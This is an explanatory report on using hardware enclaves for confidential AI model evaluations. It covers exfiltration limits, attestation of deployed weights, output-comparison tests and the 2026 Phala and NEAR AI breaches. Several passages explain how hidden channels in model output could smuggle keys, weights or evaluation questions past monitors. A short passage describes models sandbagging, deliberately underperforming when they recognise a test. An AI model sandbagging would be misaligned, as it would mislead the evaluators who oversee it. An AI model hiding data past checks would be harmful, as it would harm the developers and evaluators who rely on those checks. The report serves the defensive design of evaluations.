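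With the tool attached, the enclave made the model 33 to 38 per cent slower than the same set-up without an enclave. Tinfoil puts the usual slowdown for serving a model at 5 to 7 per cent. The difference comes mostly from the way a GPU gets its instructions. The computer's main processor sends hundreds of them for each token, and inside an enclave each one has to cross an encrypted link. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally avoids most of these crossings with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the whole sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token.

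The tool vllm-lens works by inserting small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replayed recording skips that code, so the tool has to turn CUDA Graphs off, and every instruction crosses the link separately. McCann-Sayles and Verma tested this explanation by turning CUDA Graphs off without attaching the tool:

| Set-up | Time without an enclave | Time in an enclave | Slowdown |
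|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning CUDA Graphs off accounts for 33.1 of the 38.3 per cent, and the tool itself for about five percentage points. These times apparently come from a different run, because the table lists GLM separately, with slowdowns of 6.7 per cent for normal serving and 33.4 per cent with the tool. The table gives no GLM figure for the middle case, but the explanation very likely holds for GLM too, since the mechanism is the same and the figures for the other two cases match closely.

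Other measurements support this. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that issuing one instruction to a newer B300 GPU took 7.4 microseconds outside an enclave and 26 inside. At a thousand instructions per token, the difference adds about 19 milliseconds to each token. Verma and Drean also work for Tinfoil, but a company that sells enclaves has little reason to exaggerate how much they slow a model down. NVIDIA likewise says that the delay in submitting work to the GPU is often the larger source of slowdown, and that small pieces of work are affected most.

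The percentages understate the slowdown for the evaluator. Reading activations in an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as running the model normally on an ordinary machine. Most of that increase comes from turning off CUDA Graphs, which the evaluator would have to do on any machine. For a test of a few hundred questions, a fivefold slowdown is a nuisance at most. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning CUDA Graphs off only for the layers under study, but leave this for later work. Sending many questions at once also helps. When Verma and Drean ran another large model on eight B300s, the delay the enclave added per token fell from 118 per cent with one short request to 49 per cent with 32 long ones.

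In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues, including Tlaie, wrote that tools of this kind probably needed to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone could use them reliably at scale. The trial addresses much of that concern. It is a much weaker test of secrecy, because anyone can download GLM's weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma don't mention Z.ai taking part, so there was apparently no developer to negotiate with over which layers the evaluator could see, and nobody had a reason to attack the exit. The ICML paper calls the enclave technology "production-ready" but says that the instrumentation layer still needs to be built and tested.

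### How long it takes to steal a model

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, points out that model weights are far bigger than most files anyone wants to protect. That size is the reason to control what leaves the enclave. If the enclave can send out only a limited amount of data each day, even a thief who controls everything inside has to wait to get the weights out.

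At one byte per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes (GB). (Vultr, a cloud company, loaded the similar GLM-5 across eight GPUs at about 96 GB each, which comes to slightly more.) Suppose the exit lets through 10 MB a day, a figure chosen for illustration. Then the theft takes

744,000 MB ÷ 10 MB per day = 74,400 days,

or about 204 years. A thief who could make do with a cruder copy, at four bits per weight, would still need 102. The limit has to apply to the model as a whole, though. If 20 evaluators each had their own allowance and one attacker controlled them all, the full copy would take only ten years.

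The same limit affects the evaluator very differently depending on what it wants to take home. The table assumes 500 answers of 300 tokens each, and a model with 80 layers that are each 6,000 numbers wide:

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pass/fail marks | 63 bytes | Under a second |
| 500 probe scores | 1 kilobyte (KB) | 9 seconds |
| 500 full answers | 600 KB | 1.4 hours |
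| One set of activations per question, from one layer | 6 MB | 14 hours |
| One table of 36 million weights | 72 MB | 7 days |
| All activations for every token of the answers | 144 GB | 39 years |
| All 744 billion weights | 744 GB | 204 years |

Raw activations are nearly as hard to export as the model, so an evaluator has to do most of its analysis inside the enclave and take out the conclusions. If only pass/fail marks leave the enclave, a 500-question test releases at most 500 bits, one per question. Stealing the whole model that way would take about 12 billion such tests.

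A public service can't set such a tight limit, because it has to send answers to its customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, which is more than the full size of GLM-5.1. Evaluations need very little output, so upload limits suit them much better than the commercial services the limits were first meant to protect.

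### Secrets small enough to fit

The 204 years apply only to someone who wants all the weights. A developer has other secrets, and some of them are tiny.

The width of a model's layers is one example. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out this number for several OpenAI models through the ordinary API. In its last step, a model with width h multiplies a list x of h numbers by a table W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, y = Wx. Because all the scores come from the same h numbers, they can vary in at most h independent ways, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If an attacker collects the scores for more than h prompts and makes each prompt's scores a column in a table, the number of independent columns (the table's rank) stops growing at h.

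Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last table of two small models, ada and babbage, up to certain symmetries, for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last table would cost under $2,000. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the mathematics and shows that the scores can also reveal a narrow bottleneck inside the model that counting independent columns would miss.

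These models are old, but the lesson matters more for an interface that returns activations, because the evaluator can learn the model's width without an attack, by counting the numbers in each activation vector. A width of up to 65,535 fits in two bytes, so no practical limit on the amount of data returned can keep it secret. An interface could hide the width by returning only probe scores, and hide the number of layers by giving the layers arbitrary labels.

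More seriously, the 500-bit limit wouldn't protect the key that unlocks the developer's encrypted weights, because such a key typically has only 256 bits. If the evaluator's marking code could read the key, it could encode the key in the first 256 of its 500 pass/fail marks, and a host working with the evaluator could then decrypt the entire model. The developer has to keep the key where the evaluator's code can't reach it, and delete it once the model has loaded.

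Answers are also valuable in bulk because a competitor can train a model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that there is "strong evidence" that Chinese companies do this with American models. At 10 MB a day, an evaluator could take out roughly 8,000 answers of 300 tokens, or 250,000 a month. This adds little to what a competitor can buy if the model is already on sale, but it could matter a good deal for an unreleased model, especially if the output includes the model's full reasoning, which Apollo wants evaluators to see.

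### The same sums for the questions

An evaluator's 500 secret questions would take up only 75 KB, at 600 characters each and two bits per character after compression. With a limit of 10 MB a day, they could leak in 11 minutes. The weights are about ten million times larger, so the same limit protects them for two centuries but gives the questions almost no protection.

Someone at the developer still has to receive the data. This could easily happen for legitimate reasons, because a developer worried about revealing its architecture will want to inspect whatever leaves. Full answers often repeat the question or make it obvious. Activations can also reveal the question, even though they look like meaningless numbers. In most language models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. A developer who saw the activations for every position in the prompt could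 run each possible first token through its own copy of the model, keep the one whose activations matched, and then do the same for the second token, and so on. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a prompt of 150 tokens would need at most 22.5 million tries, which a large AI company could easily run.

The developer's inference code could also hide the evaluator's questions in answers that look innocent. Where two words fit equally well, such as "begin" and "start", the code could use one to signal a 0 and the other a 1. The allowlist that Trask and colleagues propose doesn't prevent this, and the questions leak if the developer later reads the answers, for example in a published appendix.

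*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a partial defence against an intruder who uses a company's server to smuggle out its model's weights. A model produces text by a known process, so hidden messages must cause deviations from it. A checker can look for these by running the same prompt again with the same random numbers and comparing the results. Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers differently, and a clever intruder can hide messages in them.

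*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that the checker can apply after every response without accumulating false alarms. The test quickly detected intruders who didn't know the random numbers. But it failed to detect some intruders within 250 responses when they knew the numbers and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, 500 answers of 300 tokens each carry 4,500 bits, which is a tiny fraction of the weights but enough for a key or nearly four of the evaluator's questions.

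This defence also assumes that the checker has a trustworthy copy of the inference code. In an evaluation, the developer supplies the code, and if that code hides a message, running it again would reproduce the message exactly. The checker would need a plain version that the evaluator could inspect, and AVERI did not get one for Gemini.

A hard limit on the output works better. The developer's code could leak less than half of one question through 500 pass/fail marks. Sending the results only to the evaluator is better still, as long as the evaluator is careful about what it publishes.

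### Who writes the filter

The filter at the exit has to read everything that leaves, so whoever controls it has a lot of power. A developer that writes the filter and runs it on its own machines can protect its weights and architecture very well, but it also sees the evaluator's results and often the questions, much as it would through an API. It can also withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. If the evaluator controls the filter instead, it could let the developer's secrets out, and few developers would upload a valuable model on those terms.

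The fairest arrangement is for both sides to agree on an open-source filter and run it inside the enclave, where the attestation covers it. The filter should check the output's form and ignore the findings about the model. For the 500 probe scores, it could confirm that there are exactly 500 numbers and round each to one of 16 levels, which cuts the information they can carry from 8,000 bits to 2,000. The developer would learn only how many bytes had left the enclave. Each refusal would go into a log that both sides can read, so that neither could quietly block a result.

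Some developers will also want the content checked to make sure the evaluator keeps to the agreed subject. A language model in the enclave could do this, much as it could review secret code. *Auditor in a box* proposes a version that comes with proof of what the model was told to look for.

Even a fair filter helps the developer more, because limits on output volume work best for large secrets and the developer has the largest one. The evaluator's protection comes mainly from controlling who receives the output. A contract that sets a daily limit but lets the developer review what leaves protects only the developer. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that existing methods for outside testing protected evaluators' privacy less well than developers'. Letting the developer control what leaves the enclave would widen that gap.

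Strict formats also limit the evaluator. Research on a model's internals often begins with browsing raw activations without knowing what to look for, and a filter that accepts only 500 rounded numbers rules that out. An evaluator could explore on an open model such as GLM and bring a finished analysis to the secret one. But it would miss anything peculiar to the secret model, and the directions it found in GLM would not carry over, so it would have to fit its probes again inside the enclave.

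## Private inference at Anthropic and OpenAI: linking the tested model to the one in use

An evaluator's findings apply only to the weights it examined, however closely it examined them. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, then the second-highest on the site. The small print of the announcement disclosed that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. The model that people could download was different. Visitors noticed that the Arena version wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis and that the downloaded version did not. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also ranked the released version, which came 32nd.

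Outsiders could catch this because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it and compare. They can use a closed model only through the developer's service. To link that service to an enclave test, they need a hash from the serving machines that matches the hash of the tested model.

### Committing to a file without revealing it

The developer can begin by publishing a hash commitment. If w is the file of weights and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the commitment is

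c = H(w),

a string of 256 bits. Publishing c with a date and a model name ties the developer to one file. To cheat, it would have to prepare two files with the same hash, a cautious model for the test and another for customers. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer.

Nobody can reconstruct weights of several hundred gigabytes from a 256-bit hash, but the hash can be used to confirm a guess about them. If a company had built its product on an unmodified open-weight model, anyone could hash the public file and see that the two hashes match. The company could prevent this by putting a secret random number r before the weights w and publishing the hash of the combined string, H(r ‖ w). The test enclave and the serving machines would then all need r to compute the same value.

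Large models are spread over many chips, and no single machine may ever hold the whole file. The developer can cut the file into, say, eight pieces, hash each one, and hash the list of results:

c = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₈)

When a model is split across eight machines, each machine attests to the hash of its own piece, and a verifier combines the eight hashes and compares the result with c. At an assumed 2 GB per second, one machine would take about six minutes to hash 744 GB, the size of GLM-5.1 at one byte per weight. Eight machines sharing the work would take 47 seconds. A server needs to do this only when it loads the model.

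The serving machines can then use the hash to run only the tested model, as the inference enclave in *Attestable Audits* does. A user's software can check the attestation before it sends a prompt. The Cambridge design exists only as a small prototype, but Anthropic and OpenAI have the customers and machines to run such a system at scale, and both have worked on enclaves for serving their models.

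### What private inference attests to

Private inference means running a model so that its operator can't read the customer's prompts or the model's answers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta already have versions in production. It adds that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse.

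*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes Anthropic's design. According to Irregular, its two aims are to secure model weights and to keep user data private. The host starts an enclave containing a program called a loader. The loader gets the key to the encrypted weights from the developer's key management system by key release, then starts the model and accepts prompts.

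The attestation identifies the loader. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want this program to contain no secrets and nothing specific to one model, so that it can serve many models with few changes. This lets everyone inspect the loader without learning anything about the weights, but it also makes the measurement the same whichever model the loader runs. If the developer encrypted a different file and put it in the same place, the attestation would still match and the key management system would still release the key.

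In the reference design, customers never receive an identifier for the weights. The design calls for customers to be able to confirm that they have reached a genuine inference system and not a malicious program, but even this is optional. Without it, the paper acknowledges, customers have to trust the model's owner as well as the host.

Adding an identifier would require little new engineering. The loader already handles the decrypted weights, so it could hash them and include the result in its attestation. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, well within the extra signed data that Amazon's enclaves allow. Getting a developer to agree to publish the hash would be harder.

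OpenAI's system is also meant to protect customer privacy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across a customer's related requests without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives only a short signal about the type of activity. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, likewise presents attestation as a way to provide guarantees about how a provider accesses and processes data.

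On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced a trial of a companion product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers. In *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, Faisal (2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted and that the model processes them in "attested confidential environments". Customers can independently verify the security of these environments. OpenAI lists the product as an alpha (an early test version) and has given no date for general release.

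Neither OpenAI's August preview nor the coverage of the November trial mentions an identifier for the weights. In private inference generally, the certificates show which code is running, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. OpenAI could include a hash of the weights among its measurements, and perhaps does. Based on what it has announced, though, customers get evidence about who can read their data but have to trust OpenAI about which model answers them.

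Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have even less to do with the model's identity. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, they keep a company's data in its own cloud account, under its own keys, and send warnings from automated monitoring directly to the company.

Unsurprisingly, both developers started with privacy. Hospitals and banks will pay for assurance that nobody reads their records, but few customers have asked for proof that the model they use is the one an evaluator tested.

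Evaluators could still use private inference to test the deployed service, although neither developer advertises this use. An evaluator with a customer account could send its secret questions to the service, including the real system prompts and filters, instead of testing a copy in a separate enclave. OpenAI's safety processing would probably flag 500 questions about pathogens. OpenAI would then learn that somebody was asking about biological weapons, though not what the questions were, and might block the account. OpenAI could exempt the evaluator from the filters, but then the evaluator would no longer be testing the system that everyone else uses.

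### A pledge to sign outputs

Proving which version of a model is running received "considerable attention" at the AViD workshop in May 2026, where FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls this technically tractable with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor or user could check whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. The same check would help developers detect tampering with a deployed model by an employee or intruder.

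The workshop summary also quotes Anthropic's public commitment to develop a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. This comes closest to what evaluators need. If it works, a user could keep a harmful answer with proof of which model produced it. But the prototype may not become part of the public service, and the commitment as quoted doesn't specify who could check the signatures.

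Model size looks more like a problem of cost and supply than a lasting barrier to using enclaves. In May, according to the same summary, the workshop's participants considered current enclaves typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. But OpenAI's November trial offers its frontier models, and Faisal reports that the company is adding enclave capacity for a wider release. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, measured minimal slowdown when it served a model with 397 billion weights in enclave mode.

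Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the hardware. Such a proof can show that a particular committed model produced an output, without revealing the model or requiring anyone to trust a chip. MIRI estimates that this makes inference several orders of magnitude slower. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have reduced the slowdown over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for frontier models are increasingly plausible "in coming years". For now, an evaluator who wants to link the tested model to the one in use has to rely on enclaves or on comparing outputs.

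### What a matching hash leaves out

A service consists of much more than a file of weights, and the developer can change most of the rest without affecting the hash.

- A server can load the full file, hash it, and then compress the weights in memory. vLLM can do this as it loads a model. The hash matches, although the numbers that produce the answers are less precise than the ones the evaluator tested. If the developer compresses the file beforehand, the hash doesn't match, even though the two models may behave almost identically.
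- Developers often customise a model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server loads alongside the main file. A hash of the main file doesn't cover it. The server may also be able to replace weights after it has started. SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, has a route for updating weights, as Miller notes, so a hash taken at loading can go out of date.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, can change its behaviour drastically. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. xAI blamed changed instructions in the software that feeds the model, and said the underlying language model was not the cause.
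- Filters can block or alter what the model does. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Fable on 9 June 2026. According to the card, if a classifier detected that somebody was using the model for frontier AI development, the system would silently degrade the model's behaviour.
- A service may choose between several models for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the component that made this choice failed for part of a day, and Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".
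- The developer may send some traffic to machines that attest to nothing. OpenAI's trial covers a small group of customers, so even a perfect weight identifier there would provide no evidence about what ordinary ChatGPT users get.
- Developers update models under the same name. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in April 2025, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and began to withdraw it within days. Any test of the earlier version would have missed the problem.

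An update changes the hash, so the evaluator can tell that its result may no longer apply. But the hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, because correcting one weight and training for another month both produce an unrelated hash. The EU's Code lets a company skip outside testing for a model that is similar to one already found safe, and a hash can't be used to judge similarity. Somebody has to decide which updates require a new test. Tetali also lists software updates among the open challenges for private infrastructure.

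Evaluators can deal with the unattested traffic partly by spot checks. Suppose that a share f of requests goes to machines without a valid attestation, and an evaluator sends n ordinary requests at random times. The chance that it misses all of those machines is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1 per cent, the evaluator has about a 5 per cent chance of detecting nothing in 300 requests. The calculation fails if the developer recognises the evaluator's account and always sends its requests to attested machines. To prevent this, the evaluator would need many accounts that look like ordinary customers', or ordinary customers who let their own software report what it finds.

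### A deployment that passes the check

For example, suppose an evaluator tests the full weights of Wren, the invented model with the hash a41f, in an enclave on 500 secret questions about pathogens. The evaluator uses the developer's standard system prompt, which tells Wren to refuse such requests. Wren gives harmful help on 10 of the questions, or 2 per cent. The enclave signs the score together with the hash, and the developer releases the model.

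The developer also sells a version of Wren for laboratories. It uses the same weights, but its system prompt describes the users as qualified biologists who should get complete answers. Nobody tests Wren with that prompt, but if they did, it would give harmful help on 90 of the 500 questions, or 18 per cent.

A laboratory customer checks the service and finds a valid signature, the published measurement for the serving program, and weights that hash to a41f. The log lists a score of 2 per cent for a41f. All of this is correct, but the system the customer is using gives harmful answers 18 per cent of the time, nine times the tested rate. If a fifth of the traffic goes to the laboratory version, the same questions spread across the whole service would get harmful answers 5.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 18).

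The developer could close this gap by committing to a manifest, a list of everything that shapes an answer: the weights, adapters, compression settings, system prompt, filters and routing rules. The enclave would hash each item, and the customer would see that the laboratory prompt was not the one tested.

This works for products where the developer writes the system prompt. API customers often write their own, so nobody can list them all in advance. An evaluator has to test such a service with the most permissive prompts customers could use, and the score should then apply to the weights and filters under any permitted prompt.

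Developers will object that a public manifest reveals too much. Competitors could see how often a company updates its models, which products share a model and how many experimental versions it is trying out on customers. A more private variant would keep the hashes sealed. The evaluator would sign a list of the configurations it had tested, and the serving enclave would compare its own configuration with the list and show users only "tested" or "not tested". Users would then have to rely on a small open-source program to make the comparison, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

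### Comparing answers without an enclave

Outsiders can also compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers from each to a set of prompts, then test statistically whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. Comparing single answers would not work, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random.

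Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function k that scores how alike two answers are, here by counting the positions at which they match. If x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is the average over many pairs. If the two sources are identical, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

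For a prompt with a one-word answer, k can be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the trusted copy answers "large" half the time and "big" half the time, while the service answers "large" 90 per cent of the time and "big" 10 per cent. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. MMD² is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. Real samples can show a gap even when the two models are the same, so the tester also has to work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

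With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it detected a typical alteration, such as compression or further training, about three times in four. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of them differed from those of Meta's released weights. The differences don't prove cheating, since a provider may have compressed a model to save money or made a mistake in setting it up.

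For a closed model, the evaluation enclave could supply the trusted answers, as in the rough check that AVERI could have made on Gemini. If the evaluator keeps those answers, it can repeat the comparison later without the developer's cooperation.

Comparing outputs can detect many changes that a weight hash misses, including a new system prompt or a faulty server. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that a routing error had sent some Claude requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. Comparing outputs might have revealed this error.

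Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If a service answers a share f of requests with a different model, MMD² falls to f² times its value under complete substitution. In the example, sending a tenth of requests to the altered model would reduce MMD² from 0.32 to 0.0032. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting subtle changes and providers that adapt to avoid detection. Tests that use harmless prompts may also miss a difference that appears only when somebody asks about pathogens.

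A stricter comparison reruns each prompt with the random numbers that the service used, as the checks for weights hidden in a model's output do. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in *Defending against model weight exfiltration* that a token the true model would not have produced then stands out. The same check can expose a substituted model. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used 300 tokens of output to distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

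That is far better than comparing samples of text, but it requires more cooperation. The service has to disclose or fix its random numbers, and the checker needs a trusted copy of the weights. An outside evaluator could have such a copy only inside an enclave that the developer agreed to keep running. The copy also has to reproduce the service's calculations closely. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions rounding differences between chips and the assignment of tokens to different specialised sub-networks as obstacles. At the workshop, Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes both.

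### The same weights under test

Even if every component matched, the prompts in a test would still differ from those in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may sandbag, or perform worse than it can, and comparing hashes would not reveal this because the model file is the same in both cases.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify them by questioning the models, examining their internals and training them further. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones.

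## The November 2026 break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI

In November 2026, Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell private inference, disclosed break-ins. Phala was running a server in a mode that bypassed the hardware's protection, and NEAR AI had a flaw in the software inside its enclave. Nobody has reported that the hardware's encryption or signatures failed in either case. None of the evaluation pilots reported an attack on its enclave, and few attackers would have had a reason to try. Private inference companies are more exposed because their enclaves run around the clock and accept requests from strangers.

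### Phala's server in bypass mode

The security company Dragos discovered the thefts that involved Phala by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains that Dragos planted unique web links and login credentials in the prompts, so any use of a link or credential revealed which prompt somebody had read. Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host AI models, without the companies' knowledge. In the largest theft, they took every prompt that Dragos sent to one company during a few short periods in late October. The company had rejected some of these before a model processed them, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived.

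Dragos didn't name the companies. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many such hosts, announced on 22 November that it had removed three of them, but didn't name them either. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to an incident report by Phala, but it links to any security announcement a host has sent in, so the link doesn't show that Phala was one of the three. Miller writes that it apparently was, and traffic figures support this. In the month up to 11 November, OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic. It sent none after that.

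Phala serves models only from enclaves, so anyone who copied incoming traffic should have been unable to read it. But according to Miller, the server the attackers reached was running in a developer bypass mode. They also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the enclave.

A customer can guard against a bypass by checking the attestation of the server that will handle the prompt and sending nothing if the check fails. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, where this check was unlikely to happen. In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the anoni.net community repeats Dragos's warning that every company along such a route can read the whole prompt.

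The Dragos campaign also provides evidence about "zero data retention", the promise evaluators rely on when they test through an API. Some of the stolen prompts carried that setting. Separately, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. These results show that the setting can fail without the customer noticing, but they don't show how OpenAI or Google treat confidential tests.

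An evaluator could use the same method and plant a few fake credentials among its secret questions. This would catch a thief who tried to use the credentials, but not a developer that quietly trained on the questions.

### NEAR AI's missing password

NEAR AI had advertised an enclave that prevents outside access, "including from NEAR". On 8 November an attacker ran code on one of its inference servers and could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the enclave. The company explains that an enclave protects data from the host, but not from a flaw in the software it runs. The attacker went on to other systems and took account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories and settings from 18 AI agents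 on an older system that had no enclave.

Miller's account is less favorable to NEAR AI. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can turn incoming data into running code, so operators should protect it with a password. NEAR AI's settings never included one. The company's proxy, a program that receives requests and passes them to SGLang, should still have blocked outsiders' requests to such functions, but a bug let one through. NEAR AI's report mentions neither the password nor the proxy. Miller also dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, whereas the company says only that the attacker could have seen requests on the 8th, so some earlier requests may have been exposed too.

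The attestation was probably accurate throughout. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack, open-source software for running programs in enclaves. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes how dstack measures the application's settings file as well as the operating system. A customer who checked NEAR AI's server would therefore have received proof that it was running SGLang with no password. The attacker's code started later and would not have changed those measurements.

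Publishing the settings helped after the break-in, because Miller could look up the missing password in NEAR AI's public files. If the company had used closed software, outsiders would have had only its own report, which doesn't mention the password.

The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI hasn't said whether it contacted the people whose requests passed through the server that day. The browser maker Brave runs some of its Leo assistant's chats in NEAR AI's enclaves, and NEAR AI hasn't said whether the attacked server handled any of them. An evaluator in Brave's position would not know whether its questions were still secret.

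### What reviewers had noticed

Outsiders had already seen part of both problems. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

The warning about NEAR AI was more detailed. teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, has published a review of each of the dozens of software images that NEAR AI has released since July. In August its reviewers noted that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September they added that only the proxy blocked outside access to those functions. As teemoon later acknowledged, the reviews missed both steps of the exploit chain, which were the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

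Fixing the flaw that teemoon did find would probably have been enough to stop this attack. If NEAR AI had set a password in August, the attacker would have needed another way in, even with the proxy bug undiscovered. But teemoon could only publish its findings, and customers kept using the service.

Reviewers can also miss a flaw. Venice, a company that resells private inference, advertises end-to-end encryption. In November a researcher known as KTibow reported that the key used to encrypt each answer was sent in the unencrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrote that unencrypted part, so an insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had done four reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller, without noticing the flaw.

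Four independent reviews, each with a 50% chance of catching the flaw, would all miss it only one time in 16. More likely, the flaw was hard to see or the reviewers made the same assumptions about where to look. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat several clean reviews of the same files as independent evidence.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, zkSecurity's audit of dstack, which Phala commissioned. Two consultants worked on it from 26 May to 13 June 2025, for a combined total of at most 30 working days. They examined parts of dstack's code and how it builds its operating system. SGLang, NEAR AI's proxy and each company's own settings were outside the scope, so even a perfect audit would not have found the weaknesses that attackers used in November.

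The audit also left gaps in the parts that matter most for a model evaluation, because a developer would rely on them before releasing its weights. zkSecurity had overlooked some workings of the component that manages keys, and it recommended further work on that component and on the library that verifies attestations, which Phala had rewritten. It also found that checks for enclaves in debug mode were incomplete, and that there was no check for certificates the hardware manufacturer had revoked.

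They also found that code that runs just before an application starts could leak secrets. A year later, an attacker planted such a script in some customers' enclaves and may have read secret settings, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). The attacker got in through a flaw in Phala's cloud service, so the two problems may be unrelated.

Phala responded promptly to the audit, according to zkSecurity. In an update on dstack's attestation checks, Phala reported that it had fixed every finding it accepted and knew of no attacks that had exploited them. It also planned to add a start-up check that the GPU is in enclave mode. An evaluator might have assumed that dstack already did this.

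Miller knows of no private inference company that pays outsiders to report flaws in this software. Larger companies can afford more scrutiny. For example, Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclaves before their launch. Model evaluations have small budgets, so they are more likely to get as little scrutiny as dstack did unless a large developer pays.

### Who reads the code for an evaluator

Somebody has to read the code and settings that an attestation identifies. A large AI company has security engineers who can do this, but a small non-profit with 500 good questions about pathogens may not.

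The non-profit could accept the developer's assurance, but then it would be trusting the party it wants to hide its questions from. It could rely on the software's supplier, such as OpenMined, which knows its own code best but may miss its own mistakes. It could also hire a reviewer, but if reviewing part of one layer took two consultants three weeks, a full review would cost far more than most tests that take an afternoon to run.

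Several evaluators could share that cost by using the same software. With reproducible builds, each could confirm that its enclave runs exactly the version the reviewer read. Google's guest operating system would not allow this, because outsiders can't rebuild it. The reviewer should work for the evaluators, or for a body that both sides accept, and should publish the hash of the version it examined. Each update would require at least a review of the changes, so a package that rarely changes would need much less reviewing than one that changes as often as NEAR AI's.

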